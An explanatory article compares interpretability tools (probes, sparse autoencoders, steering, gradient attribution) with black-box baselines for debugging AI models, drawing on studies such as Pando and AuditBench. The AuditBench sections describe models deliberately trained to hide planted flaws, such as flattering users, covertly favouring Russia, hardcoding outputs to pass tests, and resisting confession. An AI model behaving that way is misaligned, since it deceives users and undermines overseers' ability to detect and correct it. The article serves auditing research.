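# Interpretability methods versus black-box baselines for debugging AI models

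## What is compared: looking inside a model and working from outside

Debugging an AI model means finding out why it does something its developers did not want, and then fixing it. A programmer can read ordinary source code line by line, but a neural network consists of millions or billions of weights, which are numbers set by training, and nobody can find a fault just by reading them. Black-box methods use only what goes into the model and what comes out. White-box (or internals-based) methods read or change the weights, the intermediate values that the model computes, or the gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Most white-box tools come from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model mean. The practical question is whether these tools find or fix anything that well-chosen prompts, or a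 few hours spent inspecting the training data, would miss.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a small, controlled example of such a fault. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using professional biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly, and the classifier came to rely on it. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general is called a spurious cue. Relying on gender causes no visible errors here until the classifier is given a biography that breaks the pattern, such as a male nurse's.

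Suppose the developers know only that the classifier makes odd mistakes. They could change "he" to "she" in a biography and see whether the answer changes. This requires only inputs and outputs, but somebody has to suspect gender first or try enough rewrites to discover the problem. (With a chat model, the equivalent is to prompt it in many different ways and read the answers.) The developers could also count pronouns by profession in the training data, which would quickly expose the problem if they have the data and think of pronouns. Or they could look at what the model computes while it processes a biography, find the components that respond to female-associated words, and switch those off. Marks and colleagues used this last method.

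### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using the tokens around it. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" can reflect whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) analyses a news-topic classifier in which each activation has 768 numbers. A single number rarely means anything on its own, because each one helps represent many unrelated things.

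A linear probe is the simplest way to get something readable out of an activation. Somebody collects texts and labels them, 1 if the text has some property and 0 if it lacks it, runs the model on them, stores the activations from one layer, and fits a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so that p can be read as a probability. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that it gives high probability to the correct labels, without changing the language model. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes for whether a sentence is grammatical, adds a penalty on the squared size of w, a standard way to discourage the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

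For example, an activation might have only three numbers, x = (2, 0, 1), and a probe for "this text is about a woman" might have w = (1, −1, 0.5) and b = −1.5. Then w·x + b = 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe's estimated probability that the text is about a woman is about 73%.

A text has one activation per token, but developers usually want one verdict per text. The grammaticality probe uses only the last token. A common alternative is to average the scores over all tokens, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They also try designs that keep only the highest scores, because averaging can hide one harmful passage in a long document.

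### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires somebody to name the property in advance and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires neither. It is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and its training task is to reproduce activations. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list a, and a decoder turns a back into an approximation x̂:

a = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·a + b_dec

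ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, and the two b's are learned offsets. Each entry of a is a latent (many papers say "feature") with its own direction, a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by how strongly its latent is active, then adds the results.

Since a is longer than x, an SAE with no further constraint could simply copy its input across, and nobody would learn anything. The training loss therefore has a second term:

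loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the latents' values)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes having many directions active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the intuition in *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for. Text on the internet covers a vast number of concepts, but any one sentence contains few of them. If the SAE has to rebuild each activation from a handful of directions, each direction tends to match a single concept.

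The same x = (2, 0, 1) shows the trade-off in an SAE with four latents, whose directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The encoder uses these directions with offsets −2, 0, −1 and 0, and the decoder uses them with no offset. The encoder's output is (0, 0, 0, 2.2), so only the fourth latent is active. The decoder returns 2.2 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) = (1.76, 0, 1.32), which differs from x by a squared error of 0.16. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.16 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.26. Using the first and third latents instead, at strengths 2 and 1, would rebuild x exactly, but the loss would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so training favours the single latent. When λ is below 0.2, the exact reconstruction has the lower loss, so the value somebody chooses for λ affects which latents the SAE learns.

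Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents for each token. Kerrigan and colleagues trained an SAE of this type with 6,144 latents, of which 8 can be active at a time. With either design, the reconstruction is incomplete. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and researchers have no latents to inspect for the missing part.

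### Where the labels come from

After training, the latents are numbered but have no labels. To label one, people look at the text on which it is most active. Marks and colleagues did this by hand, and also checked which output words became more or less likely when they switched the latent off. When there are tens of thousands of latents, a language model does the labelling. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the model ten phrases that activate a latent and ten that do not, and ask what the first ten share. Labels produced this way can be very specific. Peng and colleagues list "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range" and "Visual deficits".

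Labels can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that responds to Italian subjects but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer who searched the labels for "Italy" would miss it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one way to catch such errors, which is to show a language model the label and some fresh text, ask it to predict how active the latent will be, and correlate its predictions with the true values. Activations also depend on the whole text, so a snippet that strongly activates a latent inside an article may not do so when pasted in alone. Kerrigan and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave their tool to five doctoral students.

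### Ablation and steering

A label describes what a latent responds to, but not whether the model uses it. To find that out, developers usually change the latent and watch the output. One such change is ablation, which means setting a latent, or a direction, to zero or to its average value over some dataset. In the toy example, setting the fourth latent to zero subtracts (1.76, 0, 1.32) from x and leaves (0.24, 0, −0.32). If the probe above were the final step of a classifier, its score would drop from 0.73 to 0.19, so the classifier depends heavily on that latent. If ablating a latent doesn't change the output, that latent is unlikely to be the cause of the problem, even if its label suggests that it is.

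Steering instead adds a direction to the activations, or raises a latent, while the model is running. Adding the fourth direction once to x gives (2.8, 0, 1.6) and raises the score to 0.89. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, steered a chatbot with a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction until it worked the bridge into its responses. Steering does not need an SAE. In *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 language models with planted flaws, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compute one steering vector by subtracting the activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones. They add this vector at one layer while the flawed model responds, hoping the model will reveal its flaw.

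### Whose internals?

SAE papers mix two uses that look alike. Kerrigan and colleagues trained their SAE on the activations of the classifier they wanted to understand. They then ranked its latents by, for example, how often the classifier mistakes a science story for a business story when the latent is active. That is a look inside the model under investigation. (The ranking is still only a correlation, and ablation would be the test of whether the classifier uses the latent.)

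Jiang and colleagues feed documents to a reader model, a separate language model used only to process text, and record which of its SAE's latents become active anywhere in each document. Their reader is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE of 65,536 latents, and the result is a long checklist of labelled properties for every document. The documents can come from any source. If another AI wrote them, the checklist describes that AI's writing without using its activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes a version of this procedure for comparing two models, in which Llama processes the answers of both and the latents whose frequencies differ most become candidate differences. It would work just as well on two models that the investigator can reach only through a website.

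Many of the reported successes of SAEs are of this second kind. Peng and colleagues, for example, point to work that used SAEs to find which concepts in news headlines predict clicks, which is a finding about headlines and the people who read them. Smith and colleagues suggest checking a dataset with an SAE from one model before training a different, larger model on it, because they are interested in "the properties of the data, not the model". These uses are real, but they are weak evidence for the value of access to a model's internals, because the only internals involved are those of the model reading the data. For the model being debugged, the method is black-box, or a form of training-data search.

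### What each method needs

Papers disagree about what the "box" terms cover, mostly because they classify training data differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts it under "outside-the-box" access, together with documentation and source code. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts it as part of white-box access. The second usage suits an investigator who wants to know what to request from a company. For debugging, however, it obscures the difference between methods that use interpretability and methods that don't, such as a keyword search through the training data. The table therefore lists what each method needs.

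| Method | What it needs | Reads or changes the debugged model's internals? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting and reading the answers | Queries and outputs | No |
| Training-data search, by keyword or by similarity of meaning | The training data | No |
| Language model prompted to act as a detector | The text to check | No |
| Text classifier | The text and labelled examples | No |
| SAE of a reader model | The text, plus another model that already has an SAE | No |
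| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Yes |
| Steering vector | Activations, the ability to change them, and contrasting prompts | Yes |
| Logit lens, gradient attribution | Activations and output weights, or gradients | Yes |
| SAE of the debugged model | Activations and an SAE already trained on them | Yes |
| Activation-to-text tools | Activations and a second model trained to describe them | Yes |

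Besides direct questions, the black-box methods of Sheshadri and colleagues include prefilling, which fixes the opening words of the model's answer, and having a second language model write large batches of varied prompts. Among white-box methods, the logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. Gradient attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Circuit tracing follows influence from component to component through the layers. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests all three white-box methods.

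Activation-to-text tools are newer. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues train a language model to accept activations as part of its prompt and answer ordinary questions about them. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training improves both copies until the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The output is plain prose, which is very convenient, but Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and each one takes hundreds of tokens to produce.

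Probes and SAEs are both in the lower half of the table because both read a model's activations. A study that compares a linear probe with an SAE is therefore comparing two white-box methods (researchers disagree over whether a probe counts as interpretability at all). If the probe performs better, that is evidence against the SAE but not against looking inside the model. Testing whether access to internals helps requires comparing either method with one from the upper half, with comparable effort on both sides.

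The tasks on which such comparisons are possible follow one another roughly as a debugging effort would meet them:

1. Developers suspect that a model has a hidden fault and have to say what it is, often without seeing its training data.
2. They compare a new version of a model with the old one to find out what else changed besides what they intended.
3. Once they can describe a behaviour, they look for the training examples that caused it.
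4. They check a labelled dataset for patterns, like gender in the biographies, that a classifier could learn in place of the real task.
5. If a classifier has already learned such a cue, they try to remove its influence while keeping the classifier accurate.
6. When they know exactly what the problem looks like, they run a detector for it while the model is in use.

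## How to test whether internal access adds anything

Suppose an investigator finds a fault in a chatbot while using an SAE. The investigator also sent the chatbot two hundred prompts, and one of the answers openly described the fault. The SAE may have led the investigator to that prompt, or it may have contributed nothing. Finding out would require repeating the search with the same prompts and no SAE. A white-box tool can look useful on a task that prompting alone would have solved, a problem Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder.

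*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) re-examines four case studies that Anthropic had published for its natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into prose. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus a description of each behaviour that left out the cause, and in all four cases it could guess the cause from the description alone. The tool may still have saved time, and a guess still needs checking, but these case studies are weak evidence that anybody needed the activations.

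### A fair comparison, step by step

1. State the task without mentioning interpretability. Any method can attempt "make this model more honest", but only an interpretability method can "find the circuit for honesty", so a win on the second task is guaranteed and means little. Sam Marks of Anthropic, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, draws this line in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress* (2025).

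2. Give every method the same queries and the same budget. Zhong and colleagues criticize AuditBench on this point, because its black-box agent had a large budget while its SAE results came from a fixed set of 50 prompts. An imbalance like this can hide a useful white-box tool just as easily as it can flatter a useless one.

3. Tune the baseline as hard as the tool. For the honesty task, that means at least telling the model to be honest, putting examples of honest answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning on whatever honesty data the interpretability method uses. Marks wants researchers to beat the best baseline that exists, which may not be one they know about. He learned only after publishing *Sparse Feature Circuits* that deleting gendered words from the biographies works about as well as his own method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability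 team, recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only when they fail.

4. Count what the tool cost to prepare. A prompt costs almost nothing, whereas somebody has to train an SAE before it can answer its first question. The cost also includes data. Training an SAE on a fine-tuned model means running that model on a large number of inputs, and every run also produces an output. If the SAE's training used 100,000 inputs, a black-box competitor should get the model's answers to those 100,000 inputs too, and might need nothing else.

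5. Score both methods on cases that nobody used to develop them, and use enough cases. The lead author of Pando recalls tuning prompts several times until a tool seemed to work, then finding that the effect wasn't statistically significant or came from looking only at the good parts of the output. Small tests are also very noisy. In one quick check on four models, the same code scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on the next.

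The held-out cases should also include some for which rival explanations make different predictions. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors, and a neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Both explanations predict equally well on more data of the same kind, so distinguishing them requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

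Marks calls a comparison under equal conditions a "fair fight" and distinguishes it from an unrestricted one, in which the baseline may also collect new data. For the biographies, that would mean writing some about male nurses and retraining, which he expects would easily beat his method. A fair fight is the better test of whether an interpretability result is real. But a team with a broken model has no reason to restrict the baseline, and should compare the tool with everything else it could do in the same week.

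### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can contribute. Someone wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. They already have D, a set of earlier questions and answers, and V, whatever explanation the model gives when asked. Now they also get W, the output of a white-box tool. Write Acc* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, where every predictor also sees X. Then:

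0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much, on average, learning W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is expressed in nats. Learning the result of a fair coin flip gives ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

A gain of 5 percentage points requires 0.05 ≤ √(I/2), so I must be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a fair coin flip. In some cases, barely more than this minimum is enough. If the predictor starts at 50/50 and the tool moves the odds to 55/45 in one direction or the other, accuracy rises by 5 points and the information is 0.00501 nats. Because the minimum grows with the square of the gain, a 10-point gain needs at least four times as much, 0.02 nats.

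The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality. The best predictor picks the more likely answer, so its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between ½ and the probability of "yes". Learning W shifts that probability, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of the shift. By Pinsker's inequality, each shift is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average KL divergence is the mutual information, and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so accuracy can't rise by more than the square root of half the mutual information.

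A tool can provide new information about what is happening inside a model without improving the decision it is used for. Suppose the predictor is already 90% sure of "yes", and the tool raises this to 95% half the time and lowers it to 85% the other half. The tool adds about 0.014 nats of information, nearly three times the 0.005 above, but the best guess is still "yes" in every case, so accuracy stays at 90%.

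The bound makes the elicitation confounder precise. If the model's own explanation V states its rule correctly and completely, then V and X already determine Y, the mutual information is zero, and no white-box tool can improve on the best predictor from V and X. A study that never asks the model to explain itself leaves out V, and will attribute to the tool information that the explanation would have provided.

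The bound applies only to the best possible predictor, and real investigators predict less well. A tool could therefore help a person or a language model just by drawing attention to something already in the transcript. This is useful, but a better prompt might achieve the same thing with less work.

### Pando: 720 models with known rules

Zhong and colleagues built Pando, published in April 2026, to control how much a model reveals when asked to explain itself. Each of its 720 models is a copy of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, fine-tuned to make one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Every input describes ten fields, such as a car's brand, colour, price and horsepower. The model's answer depends on a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A one-field rule might be to answer yes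 if the car is used. The researchers drew a random tree for each model and kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of test inputs.

The researchers trained a third of the models to add a faithful explanation to their answers, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned only to answer yes or no. The last third learned to give the right answer with a misleading explanation, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

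The test follows the procedure above quite closely. For each model, GPT-5.1 reads the answers to 10 randomly chosen inputs, along with the output of at most one tool on those inputs, and proposes a rule that the model might follow. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to predict the answers to 90 other inputs. Only the tool output changes between methods. The prompting method is prefilling, which starts the model's response with "yes, because" or "no, because" and has the model generate ten more tokens.

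Two of the white-box tools use gradients. The first takes the plain gradient of the difference between the model's "yes" and "no" scores at each input token, then sums the sizes of these gradients over the tokens that describe a field to get one score per field. Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, also works backward from this difference to the input, but it uses modified rules at steps such as normalization and attention, where plain gradients can be noisy.

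Accuracy on the held-out inputs, in percent, was as follows.

| What the investigator gets | Faithful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten examples only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation (prompting) | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Examples and plain gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
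| Examples and SAE latents | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Examples and logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Ten examples, searched by a decision-tree program | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

When a model explains itself honestly, asking it scores highest, but its 2.4-point lead over relevance patching is within the margin of error (each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points). When the model gives no explanation, relevance patching beats the examples alone by 4.7 points. When the explanations mislead, its lead is 3.7 points, and an investigator who uses the explanations does worse than one who ignores them. That investigator also names fields from the false explanation in 21.8% of cases, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance.

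SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing never beat the ten examples by more than half a point. Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which SAE latents to show, including filtering them for words like "price" and "brand", and the results were all within about 2 points of one another.

The last row of the table is a program that uses no internals and no language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and has the rest vote. In every column, it beats GPT-5.1 working from the same examples, and on the models with misleading explanations it comes within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The program has an unfair advantage because it is built for rules that are decision trees, and a real investigator wouldn't know the rule had that form. Still, its score shows that the ten examples contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted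 from them, so some of the gain from relevance patching may come from helping GPT-5.1 use evidence it already had.

The gain also shrinks as the number of examples rises from three to 50. With three, relevance patching beats the examples alone by about 10 points on models that give no explanation or a misleading one. Internal access helps most here when queries are scarce, which is fairly unusual for developers debugging their own model.

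### Why gradients helped and SAE readouts did not

Accuracy understates what the gradient methods found. To predict a model's answers, an investigator needs both the right fields and the right thresholds, and a tree that uses four fields can have 15 branching points, each with its own condition. Zhong and colleagues therefore also score whether the investigator names the right fields. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are correct (precision) with the share of correct fields that the investigator names (recall):

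F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the rule uses three fields and the investigator names two of them and no others, precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. On models without explanations, relevance patching raises F1 by 16.8 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, while it raises accuracy by 4.7 points.

The raw outputs show how the tools differ. One of the car models answers yes if the car is used and no if it is new, so only the "condition" field matters. On one input, relevance patching gives condition the highest score, 7.85, ahead of price at 6.82 and year at 4.80. The lead is narrow, so the investigator has to check all ten inputs before trusting it. The logit lens shows the word "yes" emerging in the middle layers but doesn't help explain why. The SAE's top latents in the last layer have labels such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". Filtering for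 car-related words leaves latents about condition, but also latents about BMWs, safety and model years. The input mentions all of these topics or related ones.

Zhong and colleagues checked how general this is by splitting up the variance in the scores that each tool assigns to fields, using 80 car models and the five fields that have only two possible values. If a tool's scores depend mainly on which field is being scored, its output will be much the same whatever rule the model follows, whereas scores that depend on whether the field is part of the rule reflect the model's decision. For relevance patching, field identity explains 3% of the variance, and membership in the rule adds 56%. For plain gradients, the figures are 5% and 19%. The pattern is reversed for the logit lens (47% and 2%) and for one SAE method that favours latents which are strong here but rare elsewhere (33% and 0.2%).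 Ranking SAE latents by gradient removes the dependence on field identity, but membership in the rule still adds only 0.1%.

In one set of SAE readouts, the car's condition appears in the labels about 123 times when it matters to the decision and about 110 times when it doesn't. Colour never appears in either case. The SAE is representing what the text is about, which anyone can see by reading the input, but the investigator needs to know which part of that content the model acts on.

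One possible reason for the SAE result is that the SAEs were trained on the original Gemma model, before fine-tuning, so there was little reason to expect their dictionaries to contain a direction for a newly planted rule. Zhong and colleagues did not retrain them, partly because of the cost and partly because training on the task's own data would have leaked extra question-and-answer pairs. They tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning data to keep the models closer to the original, but this didn't help. Pando is therefore good evidence against using an off-the-shelf SAE to find a fine-tuned rule, but much weaker evidence about an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model itself.

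Pando's design favors the method behind the positive result, because the method scores words and each field corresponds to a few specific words in the input. A real fault may depend on something more diffuse, such as the tone of a conversation or a suspicion that the user is lying. The models are also small, the rules are artificial, and the investigator can't choose which inputs to ask about, although choosing good follow-up questions is a large part of ordinary debugging. For these reasons, the lead author trusts the negative results more than the positive ones and recommends Pando mainly as a sanity check.

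Better use of the existing tools seems unlikely to improve results much. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI agent, spend about 25 hours and roughly $600 trying to improve the investigator. It tested 78 versions, and the best combined relevance patching with the model's own explanations and a list of simple candidate rules. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.7% on car models and from 79.2% to 80.6% on the other two kinds of decision. Most of these gains are within the margin of error. The agent also tried SAE latents, attention weights and probes, but discarded them all.

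### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted rule gives researchers an exact answer to score against, but it may also make a tool look better or worse than it would on an ordinary fault. Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected odd behaviours that nobody had intended. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has another AI pick out surprising responses. This second AI then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

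In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script in which randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. It gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently led the model to skip the arithmetic.

Each edit becomes a test question about whether that change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 answers after reading the original conversation, either from that alone or with up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. None of the three tools tested (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs) improved the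 predictions. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the test with a second target model, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and with prompts that another AI had optimized overnight.

The tools did affect the answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. On the randomNum case, the natural language autoencoder's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which was a useful hint. On other cases the output missed the cause or was misleading. As in Pando, the tools mostly described things that were already visible in the text. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the autoencoder explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

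Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient attribution, the one family of methods that helped in Pando. They also ruled out steering and any other change to the activations. The correct answers come from intervening on the prompt, so a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment. A more basic limit is that anyone who can query the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. The test stands in for questions that nobody can settle this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The tools might do better on those questions, but their failure on this easier version is a bad sign.

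The same comparison is often missing when companies report on their own models. In a blog post about the experiments, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and that most of the case studies don't include a baseline from someone who read only the transcript. Readers usually can't tell how much of the evidence came from the activations.

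### What a tie with a simple method means

When a simple baseline does as well as an SAE, Marks sees two possible lessons. The task may have been easier than people thought, so the SAE's earlier success on it was less impressive than it looked. Or interpretability may be needed less often than people thought, which is worse news because it applies to the whole field. How strongly the result supports each conclusion depends on the baseline.

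Marks gives three examples. In an exercise where teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning worked well. Marks counts this almost entirely as a sign that interpretability is needed less often, since the search doesn't use the model's internals. In another study, linear probes found the same kind of spurious pattern in a dataset as SAEs had. Probes also read activations, so this mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another method that uses internals. The third example is the deletion of gendered words from the biographies. Marks concludes that the task was easier than he had believed, and he is now less confident that his method would work on a harder one.

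Marks doesn't think his method can be defended by saying that word deletion would obviously fail on a subtler cue. His method may have worked on the biographies only by doing something equivalent to word deletion, in which case it would fail on the subtler cue too. The original experiment showed that the method does what its designers intended. Testing whether it does anything a simpler method can't requires a task on which the simpler method fails.

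Marks also thinks that researchers have often picked the wrong tasks. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025), he argues that if a problem is easy to trigger and easy to recognize in a model's outputs, ordinary training and testing will usually beat interpretability. Internals should help more when those methods can't work well, for example when every available training example contains the misleading cue, or when a model has learned something that it doesn't reveal in its answers. On this view, we should expect a tie on visible problems, and it is weak evidence about hidden ones. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the case for interpretability harder to test, because the problems where interpretability should help most are also those where nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can get around this by planting faults in models, provided that the faults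 really are hard to elicit by prompting.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to relying so heavily on baselines. A method can reveal something true about how a model works without improving any practical score, and researchers who look only at the score may stop asking whether they have learned anything. Pando offers some support for this. On its hardest rules, which use four fields, relevance patching improves accuracy by only 3.6 points over the examples alone, but it improves identification of the right fields by 22.7 points. Reporting only accuracy would have missed most of what the tool found. For debugging, though, field identification is both the better measure and a practical one, since a developer who knows which fields matter knows where to look next.

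## Finding an unknown behaviour without the training data

In Pando, the investigator knew that the model answered yes or no and that its rule used some of ten listed fields. An auditor of a finished chatbot usually knows much less. The auditor can run the model but can't search its training data, and hasn't been told what kind of fault to look for, or whether there is one. If a fault appears only with certain users or topics, a few hundred ordinary conversations can easily miss it.

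An auditor usually alternates between gathering hints and testing hypotheses. The hints might come from a large batch of the model's answers or a list of active SAE latents, and they might suggest that the model argues against regulating AI. The auditor could then test this by asking about several AI bills and several banking bills and checking whether the model is harsher on the AI bills. Auditors normally test hypotheses by prompting even when the idea came from an SAE, so a white-box tool is only worth using if it provides better hints than more prompting would.

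### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure how much different tools help find an unknown behaviour without the training data. Each of its 56 models is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in nearly every conversation. Others appear only in certain settings. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another "solves" impossible programming problems by hardcoding the outputs needed to pass the tests.

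The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about an AI that behaves this way. They also trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour, which worked better on some than on others. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of resistance to confession give 56 models.

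The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model under test and write that model's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation). According to a blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues, it keeps a research log and a list of candidate behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to ten predictions, and a separate language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested chat alone and then chat with each of 12 tools in turn, running each setup 16 times per model, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

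Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten, if any, is right. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how often an audit would succeed.

Like prefilling, two other black-box tools change how the agent gets text out of the model. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Text completion drops the chat format and makes the model continue raw text. All three also have an expanded version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. The agent can give this model a hint about what to explore. A fourth black-box tool, Petri, is an automated tester from Anthropic that expands short scenario descriptions into long conversations. The agent can read the 50 conversations that Petri scored as most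 worrying or strange.

Here are the success rates over all 56 models for the tools where Sheshadri and colleagues state an overall figure.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, second model writes the inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, second model writes the inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, second model writes the inputs | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, agent writes its own inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
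| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and they do well because a second model writes their inputs. When the agent has to write the inputs itself, the same three sampling methods do no better than chat.

The white-box tools are SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their value depends heavily on how the model acquired its behaviour.

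| What the model learned from | Resistance to confession | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Over the four groups, the average effect of the five white-box tools is close to zero. This is largely due to honesty steering, with which the agent does 13 points worse overall. The other four tools average about 3 points better than chat. The best of them are activation oracles and a steering vector that imitates the effect of prefilling. On the models in the first row, each of these two beats chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens provide little benefit in any group.

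The black-box results are just as uneven. Text completion with a second model succeeds in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups that learned from documents. Its overall rate is 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the other two groups. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text, so the tool partly recovers training data that the auditor doesn't have. It should work less well on a model that never read a description of its own fault. On the hardest group, models that learned from conversations and strongly resist confessing, no tool beats chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 do worse.

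The imbalance that Zhong and colleagues criticized applies to the logit lens and activation oracles as well as to SAEs. The agent sees what these tools produce on 50 general prompts but can't apply them to its own prompts. AuditBench is good evidence that these particular white-box tools perform worse than bulk prompting, but an agent that could run an SAE on any conversation might do better.

### Two audits in detail

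One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the user brings up specific legislation. In the version that learned from documents and has weaker resistance to confession, an agent with only chat found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, the agent found it in 8. The latents had labels about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy and kept asking until it found that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

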